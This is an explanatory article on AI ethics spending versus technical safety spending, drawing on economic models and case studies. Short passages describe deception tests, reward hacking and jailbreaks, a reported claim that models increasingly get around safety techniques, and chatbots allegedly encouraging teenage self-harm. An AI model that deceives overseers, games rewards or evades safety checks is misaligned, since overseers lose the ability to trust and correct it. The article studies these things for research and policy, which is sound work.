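# The cost of ethical AI and company underinvestment in social-impact work

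## Ethics, social-impact and technical safety work in AI companies

Ethical AI is the practice of designing, building and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems with attention to their effects on people and society. It costs money because companies that take it seriously pay staff to look for harms, obtain data from people who agreed to supply it, run studies with users, hire outside reviewers and keep up with the law. Critics say that AI companies spend too little on this work, and less than they spend on technical safety, the research and engineering meant to make AI models reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. This claim is hard to check, partly because the two kinds of work overlap and partly because companies rarely publish what they spend on either.

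### What the work consists of

Social-impact work, also called ethics work, means finding and reducing an AI system's effects on people and society, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, bad labour conditions and environmental cost. Developers can do some of it before a model has any particular use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides what they can examine at that stage into seven categories: biased or stereotyped output, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

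Other social-impact work concerns a single product. Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications. An analyst collects past applications from people whom human reviewers judged qualified, then counts how many the model rejected in each group. If the model rejected 30 of every 100 qualified women and 15 of every 100 qualified men, its error rate for women is twice that for men, and someone has to find out why and decide whether to launch. The calculation takes minutes, but the work also requires records of applicants' sex or ethnicity, a defensible rule for who counts as qualified, and a manager willing to delay the launch.

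Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives an example of environmental work in which a company measures the energy and water its large training runs use, reports the figures publicly, and schedules training for hours when the electricity grid emits less carbon.

Technical safety includes alignment (training and testing a model so that it behaves as its developers or users intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). One task is to test whether a model deceives its overseers. Testers set up a situation in which breaking a rule would help the model finish its job and nobody appears to be watching. They then compare the model's account of what it did with the log of its actions. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, they read that too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*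 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found inspection of written reasoning only in the safety papers. Methods that bring affected people into the design of a system were common in the ethics papers and almost absent from the safety papers.

Safety researchers do study people when a question requires it. In a human uplift trial, one group of volunteers uses a model to attempt a task, such as one related to making a weapon, and another group attempts the same task without the model. The difference in their success shows how much danger the model adds. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes such trials among its measures of how well a developer assesses risk.

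### Where the two overlap

Filtering harmful content is both social-impact work and technical safety work. Many developers place a classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden categories, between the user and the main model. The same classifier may block both racial abuse and instructions for making a nerve agent, and the same engineers may maintain it for both purposes. Reuel and colleagues count tests for hate speech as social-impact evaluation. In a survey it sent to companies, the Future of Life Institute gave safety classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as examples of a technical safety team's work.

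*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classifies tens of thousands of conference papers, and it sorts those that could count as either ethics or safety by their purpose. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics, unless the researchers treat the bias mainly as a safety problem, for instance by building guardrails against it. The rule is workable, but it can put work on the same product into different categories. Building a filter for toxic language may count as safety, while checking whom the filter treats unfairly counts as ethics. *Whose Safety?* cites several papers that found such filters harm speakers of African American English.

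Privacy leakage is also hard to classify. A language model can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them, including names and telephone numbers. Reuel and colleagues count testing for this as social-impact work. Silva and Oduro classify training methods that protect personal data as ethics, and attacks that extract the data from a finished language model as safety. Under their division, the work of an engineer trying to exploit a leak would count as safety spending, and the work of an engineer trying to close the same leak would count as ethics spending. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found researchers in both fields working on the same remedies, including machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget part of what it learned.

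Many studies count ethics, social-impact and technical safety work together as "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work in the industry, using search terms that ranged from "fairness" and "biases" to "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). Stanford HAI likewise puts fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability in one framework with security, safety and robustness. Such broad categories are reasonable for a broad survey, but a company could double its "responsible AI" budget by hiring only security engineers, and a reader could not tell from the total.

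The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems should count as AI safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They concede that safety researchers tend to use the term for catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of engineering. Under the broader definition, a shortage of money for social-impact work would be a shortage within AI safety, so anyone comparing "safety" and "ethics" budgets has to know which definition the company used.

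### How the two fields arose

Both fields have older roots in the ethics of technology, the social study of science and the engineering of safe machinery. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write that the two became distinct fields in the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in practice.

AI ethics grew out of documented failures. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors for some combinations of skin colour and sex than for others. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. Researchers in this tradition look for the source of harm both in the software and in the setting where people build and use it, a view they call sociotechnical. Two of the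 field's main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), began in 2018. According to Deng and colleagues, most technology companies began to engage actively in responsible AI the same year.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a future machine more intelligent than people might escape human control. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave the field much of its direction.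 Silva and Oduro, critics of the safety field, follow accounts that place its institutional rise in 2023. They argue that frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models), government safety institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks get measured.

Ethics and safety researchers tend to have different backgrounds and employers, though the divide is less neat than the histories of the two fields suggest. Ethics researchers include computer scientists who study fairness or how people use computers, along with sociologists, lawyers and philosophers. They work mostly in universities, but also in nonprofits such as the Distributed AI Research Institute and corporate laboratories such as Microsoft Research. Safety researchers come mainly from machine learning, computer science and mathematics, with some from philosophy and policy. They work at companies such as Anthropic,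 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few university centres.

Safety researchers publish at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or post their work informally on company websites and forums such as LessWrong. While collecting papers in 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety. Ethics researchers use the general conferences as well as their own, but the two groups seldom write papers together. Even so, 77 of the 93 researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed placed themselves in more than one area of the work. Most of those respondents came through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so the figure probably overstates how many researchers work in both fields.

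Safety work is more established inside AI companies than social-impact work. An article in The Verge, excerpted in beSpacific's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, described a nine-person team at Anthropic that studies the effects of AI on society. According to the article, nearly every major AI company has some kind of safety team, but Anthropic's main competitors have no direct equivalent of this one. Policy, legal or product staff at those competitors may still do social-impact work under another name. Anthropic calls its group a technical research team that works closely with its policy and safeguards staff.

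### Three standards for "too little"

Underinvestment means spending below some standard, and people who use the word often leave the standard unstated. Economists would compare a company's spending with the social optimum, the level at which one more dollar of work would prevent just one dollar of harm, counting harm to everybody. Much of the harm from a biased hiring model falls on rejected applicants, who neither sold the software nor bought it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it does not appear in the company's accounts. The social optimum is the most important standard for public policy, but it is also the hardest to apply because someone has to put a dollar value on the harm. The Future of Life Institute lists wrongful deaths, effects on education and environmental damage among the harms that are hard to measure or compare between companies.

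A company can be judged by its own promises without such a price. If a developer pledged to test every model for bias and did not, it fell short, whatever the test was worth. But companies write these promises and can change them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with a durable one.

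Making no commitment on discrimination helps a company even more than revising one, because the company then has no commitment to break. Frontier developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers would make them act. Silva and Oduro found that these cover the same few subjects: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Most contain no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

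Companies also tend to promise activities without naming sums. OpenAI was an exception. It told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation had committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", and had promised to invest at least the first $1 billion of that within twelve months of March 2026. Outsiders can check a figure like that, but they would learn little from it about social-impact work, since most of what OpenAI lists under resilience is testing, industry standards and safety research.

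The remaining standard for judging a company's spending on social-impact work is its spending on technical safety. This comparison requires only the two figures and an agreed boundary between the two kinds of work, without a price on harm or a pledge. However, no principle requires the figures to match. Technical safety work can involve running a large model many thousands of times, which takes expensive computing power, while social-impact work can involve interviewing fifty content moderators, which takes travel, translation and patience. A sensible budget for one is therefore a poor guide to a sensible budget for the other. Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve priority.

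A company can meet some of these standards and fail others. One developer might promise a yearly bias audit, carry it out, and spend $2 million each on social-impact work and technical safety. It would have kept its promise and funded the two equally, but if another $1 million of auditing would spare job applicants $5 million in lost wages, it would still be spending well below the social optimum. Another developer might pledge $25 million for social-impact work, spend $20 million, and put $100 million into technical safety. It would have broken its promise and spent five times as much on safety, but society would lose nothing from the shortfall if the next dollar of social-impact work would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A gap between the two budgets is therefore weak evidence that a company harms the public by spending too little on social-impact work.

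### Why the evidence is indirect

Companies rarely break down their budgets by type of work, and asking them directly has produced little information. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to describe their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time technical staff each had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+". The survey had no matching question about social-impact staff, so even complete answers would not have allowed a comparison between the two. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little.

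Outsiders can fill some of the gap, since anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias. But as Reuel and colleagues point out, only the developer can report with authority on where its data came from, what the work cost and how it treated the people who moderated content. The developers they interviewed gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement.

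Published headcounts would need interpretation too. Anthropic has combined its societal-impacts group, its economic researchers and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do, into a single institute staffed by machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists. A budget for that institute would cover both social-impact and technical safety work, and an outsider could not tell how much went to each.

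Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of spending. Some record how many hours a project team spends on ethics, or collect the prices of audits, consented data and annotators' labour. These figures give the cost of one unit of work, but not how many units a company buys. Surveys and interviews cover what managers say they value and what obstacles ethics staff face, but seldom the size of a budget. Publication counts are easy to repeat each year, but they leave out teams that test for bias every week and publish nothing. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, show that somebody ran a test, but almost never what it cost. Job listings, staff profiles and news of layoffs come closest to measuring spending, because salaries are a large part of it, though job titles can leave out much of what people do.

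## What economic theory predicts about company spending

A profit-seeking company pays for work when it expects to earn back more than the work costs. Because much of the harm that social-impact work prevents is an externality, economic theory predicts companies will buy less of it than society would want, even if every manager agrees that the work is useful. Under the same theory, companies have a reason to spend more on technical safety, but their spending on preventing catastrophes is hard to explain.

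### Who gets the benefit

Suppose a developer can buy up to four units of work, such as audits, at $1 million each. It starts with the worst problems, so each unit prevents less harm than the one before. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Unit of work (cost $1m) | Benefit to society | Company's return if it captures 40% | Company's return if it captures 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5m | $2m | $4m |
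| Second | $3m | $1.2m | $2.4m |
| Third | $2m | $0.8m | $1.6m |
| Fourth | $0.8m | $0.32m | $0.64m |

Society does best with three units, because the fourth costs more than the harm it prevents. The company considers only its own return, which comes from extra sales, avoided lawsuits and a better reputation. If it captures 40% of the benefit, it buys two units, since the third would return $800,000 for $1 million. If it captures 80%, it buys three, the best number for society. If it captures 15%, even the first unit loses money, so it buys none, though society would have gained $7 million from three.

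The 80% column can represent technical safety and the 40% column social-impact work, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, whereas many of the people a bias audit protects are not customers. Both kinds of work have the same value to society in this example, but the company would spend $3 million on technical safety and $2 million on social-impact work, even if nobody there dislikes ethics.

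Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe three forces that raise the share of safety's benefits that a company captures: customers who pay more for safer products, liability law and regulation. They expect all three to be weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm also falls on third parties, such as defendants who get unfair scores from a court's risk-assessment software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. It gives the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

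To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus warning investors of risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus presents job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic and contains little about costs to anyone else. Chakravorti's register of 103 AI risks includes people the prospectus leaves out: someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. These cases come from the use of AI in general, and Anthropic did not cause them. Because a prospectus is written for investors, its omission of outsiders is also weak evidence of how much a company spends on protecting them.

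### Whether technical safety improves the product

The prediction of unequal spending depends on technical safety work being better for business than social-impact work, which is clearly true of some technical safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend.

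In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable AI models also do better on safety tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and compared it with the model's results on safety tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences and which they counted as an alignment test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores ranked the models identically. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Most of the bias tests showed no such correlation with capability.

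A developer that builds a more capable model tends to get better alignment scores, but not necessarily less bias. This supports the idea that alignment and product quality go together. But it also means a company can raise its alignment scores by building a bigger model, without paying for any safety work. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such gains as progress on safety. Their correlations don't measure how much money either kind of work earns.

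Even when safety does improve the product, the company that pays for it may not receive the gain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's does not. Both can pay for safety training, which in this model includes training against toxic language and unqualified advice. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

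c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β how fast extra data reduces them. Each additional batch of data helps less than the last, as in the invented example.

The provider earns money from safety only by charging the agencies more for access. Under a subscription fee, it keeps a share φ of the gain, where φ depends on its bargaining power. Tsoy assumes that n units of the provider's general training data are worth only n^ρ to an agency, with ρ between 0 and 1, because the data suits each agency's needs imperfectly. If the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider uses φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount of data that would maximise the whole industry's profit, or a quarter of that amount when φ and ρ are both one half.

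In that case, however, the agencies make up the difference with their own data, so the chatbots end up equally safe but at a higher total cost. A small safety budget at the provider is therefore weak evidence of an unsafe product, unless the provider's customers do no safety training. Tsoy's benchmarks are industry profit and a measure of welfare that includes consumers' gains from buying the product but not their losses from accidents. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. The recommended spending would probably be higher under a benchmark that counted harm to everybody.

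### Competition

Competition can increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. But fierce competition can reduce spending, because it leaves each agency with less profit to protect.

Askell and colleagues, who were all affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote, are more pessimistic because the companies in their analysis compete on speed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers can each test a new model fully or skip some of the tests. If both test, each earns $10 million. If both skip, accidents damage trust in both products and each earns $6 million. If only one skips, it launches first and earns $12 million, while the other earns $4 million. Whatever its rival does, a developer earns $2 million more by skipping.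 Both therefore skip, and each earns $4 million less than if both had tested. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each has a reason to break it.

A $3 million fine for skipping testing would solve the problem, because testing would then earn more whatever the rival did. A smaller reward for launching first would also help. If skipping alone earned $9 million instead of $12 million, a developer would do better to test as long as it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to test too. Trust would then matter, and a developer could build it by letting others check its work. Cooperation also becomes more likely if companies gain more when all of them are careful, lose less by being the only careful one, or lose more when none are careful.

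Microsoft's position on facial recognition fits this reasoning. Safeguards against misuse cost money, and a company that would face no penalty for misuse has little to gain from paying for them. Microsoft asked for regulation that would make every company invest in reducing the risks. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development to allow a focus on safety, and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Companies caught in a collective-action problem would behave like this, but so might companies with no wish to slow down, because asking for a joint slowdown requires little of them.

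The race also depends on a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be none, since later entrants can learn from a leader's mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. A race explains low spending on both technical safety and social-impact work better than it explains a gap between the two. It would widen the gap only if social-impact work delayed launches more than technical safety does, or added less to the product.

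### Rewards for measurable work

A company can also neglect work that its own managers want done. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The bonus doesn't penalize a lesson on creative writing, but the teacher could earn more by spending that hour on test practice.

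In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and gets tired according to the total. The employer sees only a noisy score for the first task, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a salary β plus a bonus α for each point. The worker's pay, after allowing for tiredness and for the risk of an unlucky score, is worth

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

where C is the cost of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of noise in the score. An extra hour on the first task earns α, and an extra hour on the second earns nothing. Suppose a worker on a fixed salary would willingly do a reasonable amount of both. Any bonus for the first task then draws effort away from the second. If the employer needs both, the best bonus may be zero, even though the first task is easy to measure and the worker would respond to the money.

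Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning applies easily to AI, though they did not write about it. A product team's bonuses might depend on the launch date, the number of users and benchmark scores. A week spent interviewing content moderators would improve none of these, so the team's manager may cancel the interviews despite sincerely valuing them.

In their model, the employer has two remedies. It can weaken the bonuses for the competing tasks, or it can put the tasks that are hard to measure into a separate job with a fixed salary. A company that sets up an ethics team is using the second remedy. This protects the team's time but doesn't change the bonuses of the product team, whose cooperation the ethics team usually needs.

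However, some social-impact work is easy to measure, and some technical safety work is hard to measure. Comparing a hiring model's error rates is far easier than finding out whether a model is hiding its aims. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. The multitask model therefore predicts neglect of the hard-to-measure parts of both fields. It predicts a gap between the fields only if social-impact work has more of these parts.

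### Why companies pay to prevent catastrophes

The externality argument predicts that companies will spend even less on preventing catastrophes than on preventing bias, because nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give such disasters too little weight for this reason. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Yet the leading developers employ teams to prevent catastrophes, which makes this a difficult case for the argument.

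One explanation is that the companies' leaders believe AI is dangerous and are willing to pay to reduce the danger. Nolan reports that Amodei sees a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Delaney and colleagues observe that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also have the power to act on that motive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

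This structure would equally allow heavy spending on reducing discrimination or improving labour conditions, so the choice between the two kinds of work depends on what the founders believe. They have accepted costs for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the president then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

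It is unclear how long such beliefs can withstand investor pressure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now, as a $1 trillion public company, losing allies who helped create it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as more money is at stake.

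An ordinary profit motive can lead a company to fund safety work, which may improve its reputation, its products and its readiness for regulation. A reputation for safe development attracts customers and scarce researchers, some of whom would refuse to work for a developer they considered reckless. Methods that keep a model from helping with a cyberattack may also make it better at following instructions in ordinary use. Research done now can prepare a company for rules it expects later, such as a requirement to explain a model's decisions.

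One of their findings suggests that founders' beliefs are not enough to make companies fund safety research that has little commercial value. They identified three types of safety research that companies have little commercial reason to pursue: building small deceptive models to study deception, managing the interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Only 3 of the 80 company papers they collected were about any of these. Founders who cared only about preventing catastrophe would presumably have funded more of this research, though they may have thought it unpromising or kept the results private.

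These explanations preserve the theory, but they could also make it impossible to disprove if every dollar spent on safety counts as an investment in reputation. To test the theory, researchers have to say in advance which work makes a company money, and then compare that with its budget.

### Whether the gap is a mistake

A company may have understandable reasons for spending less on social-impact work and still be wrong to do so. Critics of the safety field argue that its concern with future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp write that companies like distant risks because these do not threaten their business models. They reason that profits will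 continue if AI stays under control and will no longer matter if it wipes out humanity.

The distraction argument assumes that money spent on catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to social-impact work, but a founder who fears extinction might have spent it on more computing power. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, noted that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. That fits the distraction argument, but it would also fit a general round of cuts that spared the founders' favourite projects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and social-impact work are both concerned with transparency, reproducible research and weak governance, so progress on these would help both. Müller and Spielkamp's account of companies' motives leaves out disasters short of extinction, after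 which a company would still face lawsuits, regulators and lost customers.

Engineers sometimes defend the gap by saying that ethics advice is too vague to use. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. That is true of some of the advice, but the hiring audit described earlier is as specific as most safety tests. Other advice sounds vague to engineers because it is addressed to managers. "Do not sell this system to landlords" is clear, but engineers can't carry it out by changing the code. If a problem is poorly defined, somebody has to do the research that defines it, as Amodei and colleagues did for safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Precise numbers can also mislead. Ren and colleagues found that alignment tests measured mostly general capability.

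A more ambitious defence of the gap appeals to the size of the stakes. If there is a 1% chance that eight billion people will die, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and work that removed one ten-thousandth of the risk would save 8,000 lives on average. Counting all future generations as well gives far larger numbers. The conclusion follows if somebody can estimate the probability, the work reduces it, and it is right to add up harms in this way.

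Müller and Spielkamp object to each of these steps. Estimates of the probability are personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Forecasters may also overlook dangers that develop through a long chain of causes. For instance, human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might then fail to cooperate against a real threat to survival. Müller and Spielkamp also hold that a gain in expected lives cannot simply cancel a violation of somebody's rights.

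Defenders of spending on catastrophe prevention can reply that a rough estimate is better than treating the risk as zero, and that their argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. Amodei's estimate of at least 10%, if roughly right, would justify a great deal of work for the sake of people alive today. But the size of a risk does not determine where the next dollar should go. If a company already spends $500 million on preventing catastrophe and $5 million on social-impact work, another million might do more good in the smaller budget, even if catastrophe is a far greater danger. Neither side has good estimates of what the next million would achieve.

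Others think companies are the wrong organisations to do social-impact work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop developers from doing or publicising research that could hurt sales or invite regulation. It treats lawsuits as early warnings of harms that companies have failed to investigate. Its examples include suits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. It also criticises companies for concentrating on malicious users while ignoring similar harm from ordinary commercial use. If outsiders are more honest than companies and know more about the people affected, a small in-house team might be the right choice.

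Outside researchers can't inspect private data, delay a launch or redesign a product, and somebody has to pay them. If a company funds independent researchers and acts on their findings, its spending on social impact may be adequate even though its own staff is small. If it leaves the work to underfunded universities, the shortage remains. A developer's conflict of interest affects technical safety as well, since it is no keener to publish evidence that its model is deceptive than evidence that it is biased. That is a good reason to have outside reviewers for both kinds of work, but it doesn't justify staffing one and neglecting the other.

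### Predictions that evidence can check

The theory predicts most clearly that when a court or a new law makes developers pay for a particular harm, they will spend more to prevent it, while their spending on similar harms that carry no penalty will stay about the same. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards and higher fines for accidents both increase investment, though very strict rules can drive a provider out of the market.

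Small penalties may have no effect on spending. In the invented example, a fine that raised the company's share of the benefit from 40% to 45% would not lead it to buy the third unit, because that unit would still lose money. At 55%, the company would buy it. The theory is therefore compatible with a weak law failing to change spending, but the failure of a severe and well-enforced law would be strong evidence against the theory.

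Theory also predicts that companies will spend more on the problems that paying customers notice and care about. A developer would therefore spend more on protecting its business customers' confidential data than on improving conditions for the people who label its training data. If customers care about a harm but can't see it, spending to reduce it should rise once somebody publishes a reliable comparison of products.

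Economic theory predicts that making a harm easier to measure will change company spending, even if the law and customers' wishes stay the same. If researchers release a cheap standard test for a harm, companies should do more about that harm and perhaps less about harms that take fieldwork to measure. This prediction is hard to test separately from the one about liability, because a harm that is easier to measure is also easier to prove in court. The best evidence would come from how companies respond to a new test for a harm that no law yet penalises.

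If founders' beliefs are the main influence on spending, developers with similar customers and the same legal duties should divide their budgets very differently, and a company's division should change when new people take control. Anthropic's move to the stock market offers a partial test. Its founders keep their votes, so if their beliefs decide the budget, the company should maintain its spending on catastrophic risk even in areas that don't help sales. If investor pressure matters more, those areas should be among the first to shrink.

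## Case studies of the working time that ethics adds

Hardly anyone has recorded what ethics work costs in a real software project, although economic theory treats it as something a company can buy at a known price. Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) made an early attempt in *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?* They adapted a method for estimating the cost of software quality and used it to describe three small projects in which ethics was a key requirement. Their records have large gaps but are detailed enough to estimate how much time went into meetings about ethics in one project.

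### A framework from software quality

In 1998 Slaughter and colleagues divided the cost of software quality into conformance costs, which a company pays to do the work properly, and nonconformance costs, which it pays when poor work fails. Conformance costs cover prevention, such as training staff and reviewing designs, and appraisal, such as testing and auditing. Nonconformance costs cover internal failures, which the company finds and repairs before delivery, and external failures, which reach the customer and lead to repairs, damages or lawsuits.

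Kemell and Vakkuri argue that ethics has a similar cost structure. The developer of a model that sorts job applications would pay prevention costs to teach its engineers about discrimination, and appraisal costs to compare the model's error rates for men and women. If the comparison revealed a problem, the expense of retraining the model before launch would be an internal failure cost. If nobody made the comparison and a rejected applicant sued, the settlement would be an external failure cost.

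These categories leave out externalities, such as the wages lost by applicants who never sue. The framework can therefore help a manager work out whether ethics saves the company money, but not whether the company spends as much on it as would be best for society.

Kemell and Vakkuri also divide the costs and returns by phase. Ethics investment is the initial expense of training staff, hiring experts, adopting a method and changing how the team works. Ethics maintenance is the continuing expense of meetings, documents and experts' salaries. Ethics revenue is whatever the company gets back, such as extra sales or savings from avoided failures. Their three projects were proofs of concept, so they provide evidence about investment and a little about maintenance, but none about revenue.

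### Three projects

All three projects used some version of ECCOLA, a method for discussing ethics during software development. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) describes a deck of 21 cards on themes such as data, fairness and accountability. Each card explains why an issue matters, suggests what to do about it and gives an example. The card on communication, for instance, prompts developers to consider whether users know they are dealing with an AI system.

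*A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that teams using ECCOLA repeat in every sprint, a short development period, often two weeks. The team first selects the relevant cards and records why it chose them. While building the software, it consults the cards and records what it did about each. At the end of the sprint, it reviews those actions and picks cards for the next sprint.

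One of the three projects was a blockchain system that researchers and industry built together. A single developer handled the ethics work and called an outside expert when necessary. Another was a machine-learning tool that made predictions for education. Its customer wanted to explore the ethical issues, and all four developers took part, with an outside expert available every week. The third was a voice-recognition system that a design agency commissioned from a consulting company. The agency asked for ethical software, and three developers and a product manager shared the ethics work.

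The table gives the length of each task, without multiplying by the number of people present.

| Task | Blockchain | Education | Voice recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting to decide on including ethics | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Training | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Ethics kickoff meeting | None listed | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Regular meetings | 1–2 hours per planning meeting, partly on ethics | 1 hour a week with the expert | 1 hour a week, partly on ethics |
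| Using the ethics method during development | Hours unknown | Hours unknown | Hours unknown |
| Calls to the expert | Hours unknown | None listed | None listed |
| Extra documents | 1–5 sheets per sprint | 1–2 sheets per sprint | None listed |

In each project, the teams did much of the separate ethics work at the start, when they had to decide what ethics meant for their product. Later they handled most ethics work in ordinary meetings. This is good practice, but it makes the time spent on ethics harder to measure. When a team discusses fairness for ten minutes of an hour-long planning meeting, nobody logs the ten minutes. A low figure for ethics maintenance may therefore mean that the work came to take less time, or only that it went unrecorded.

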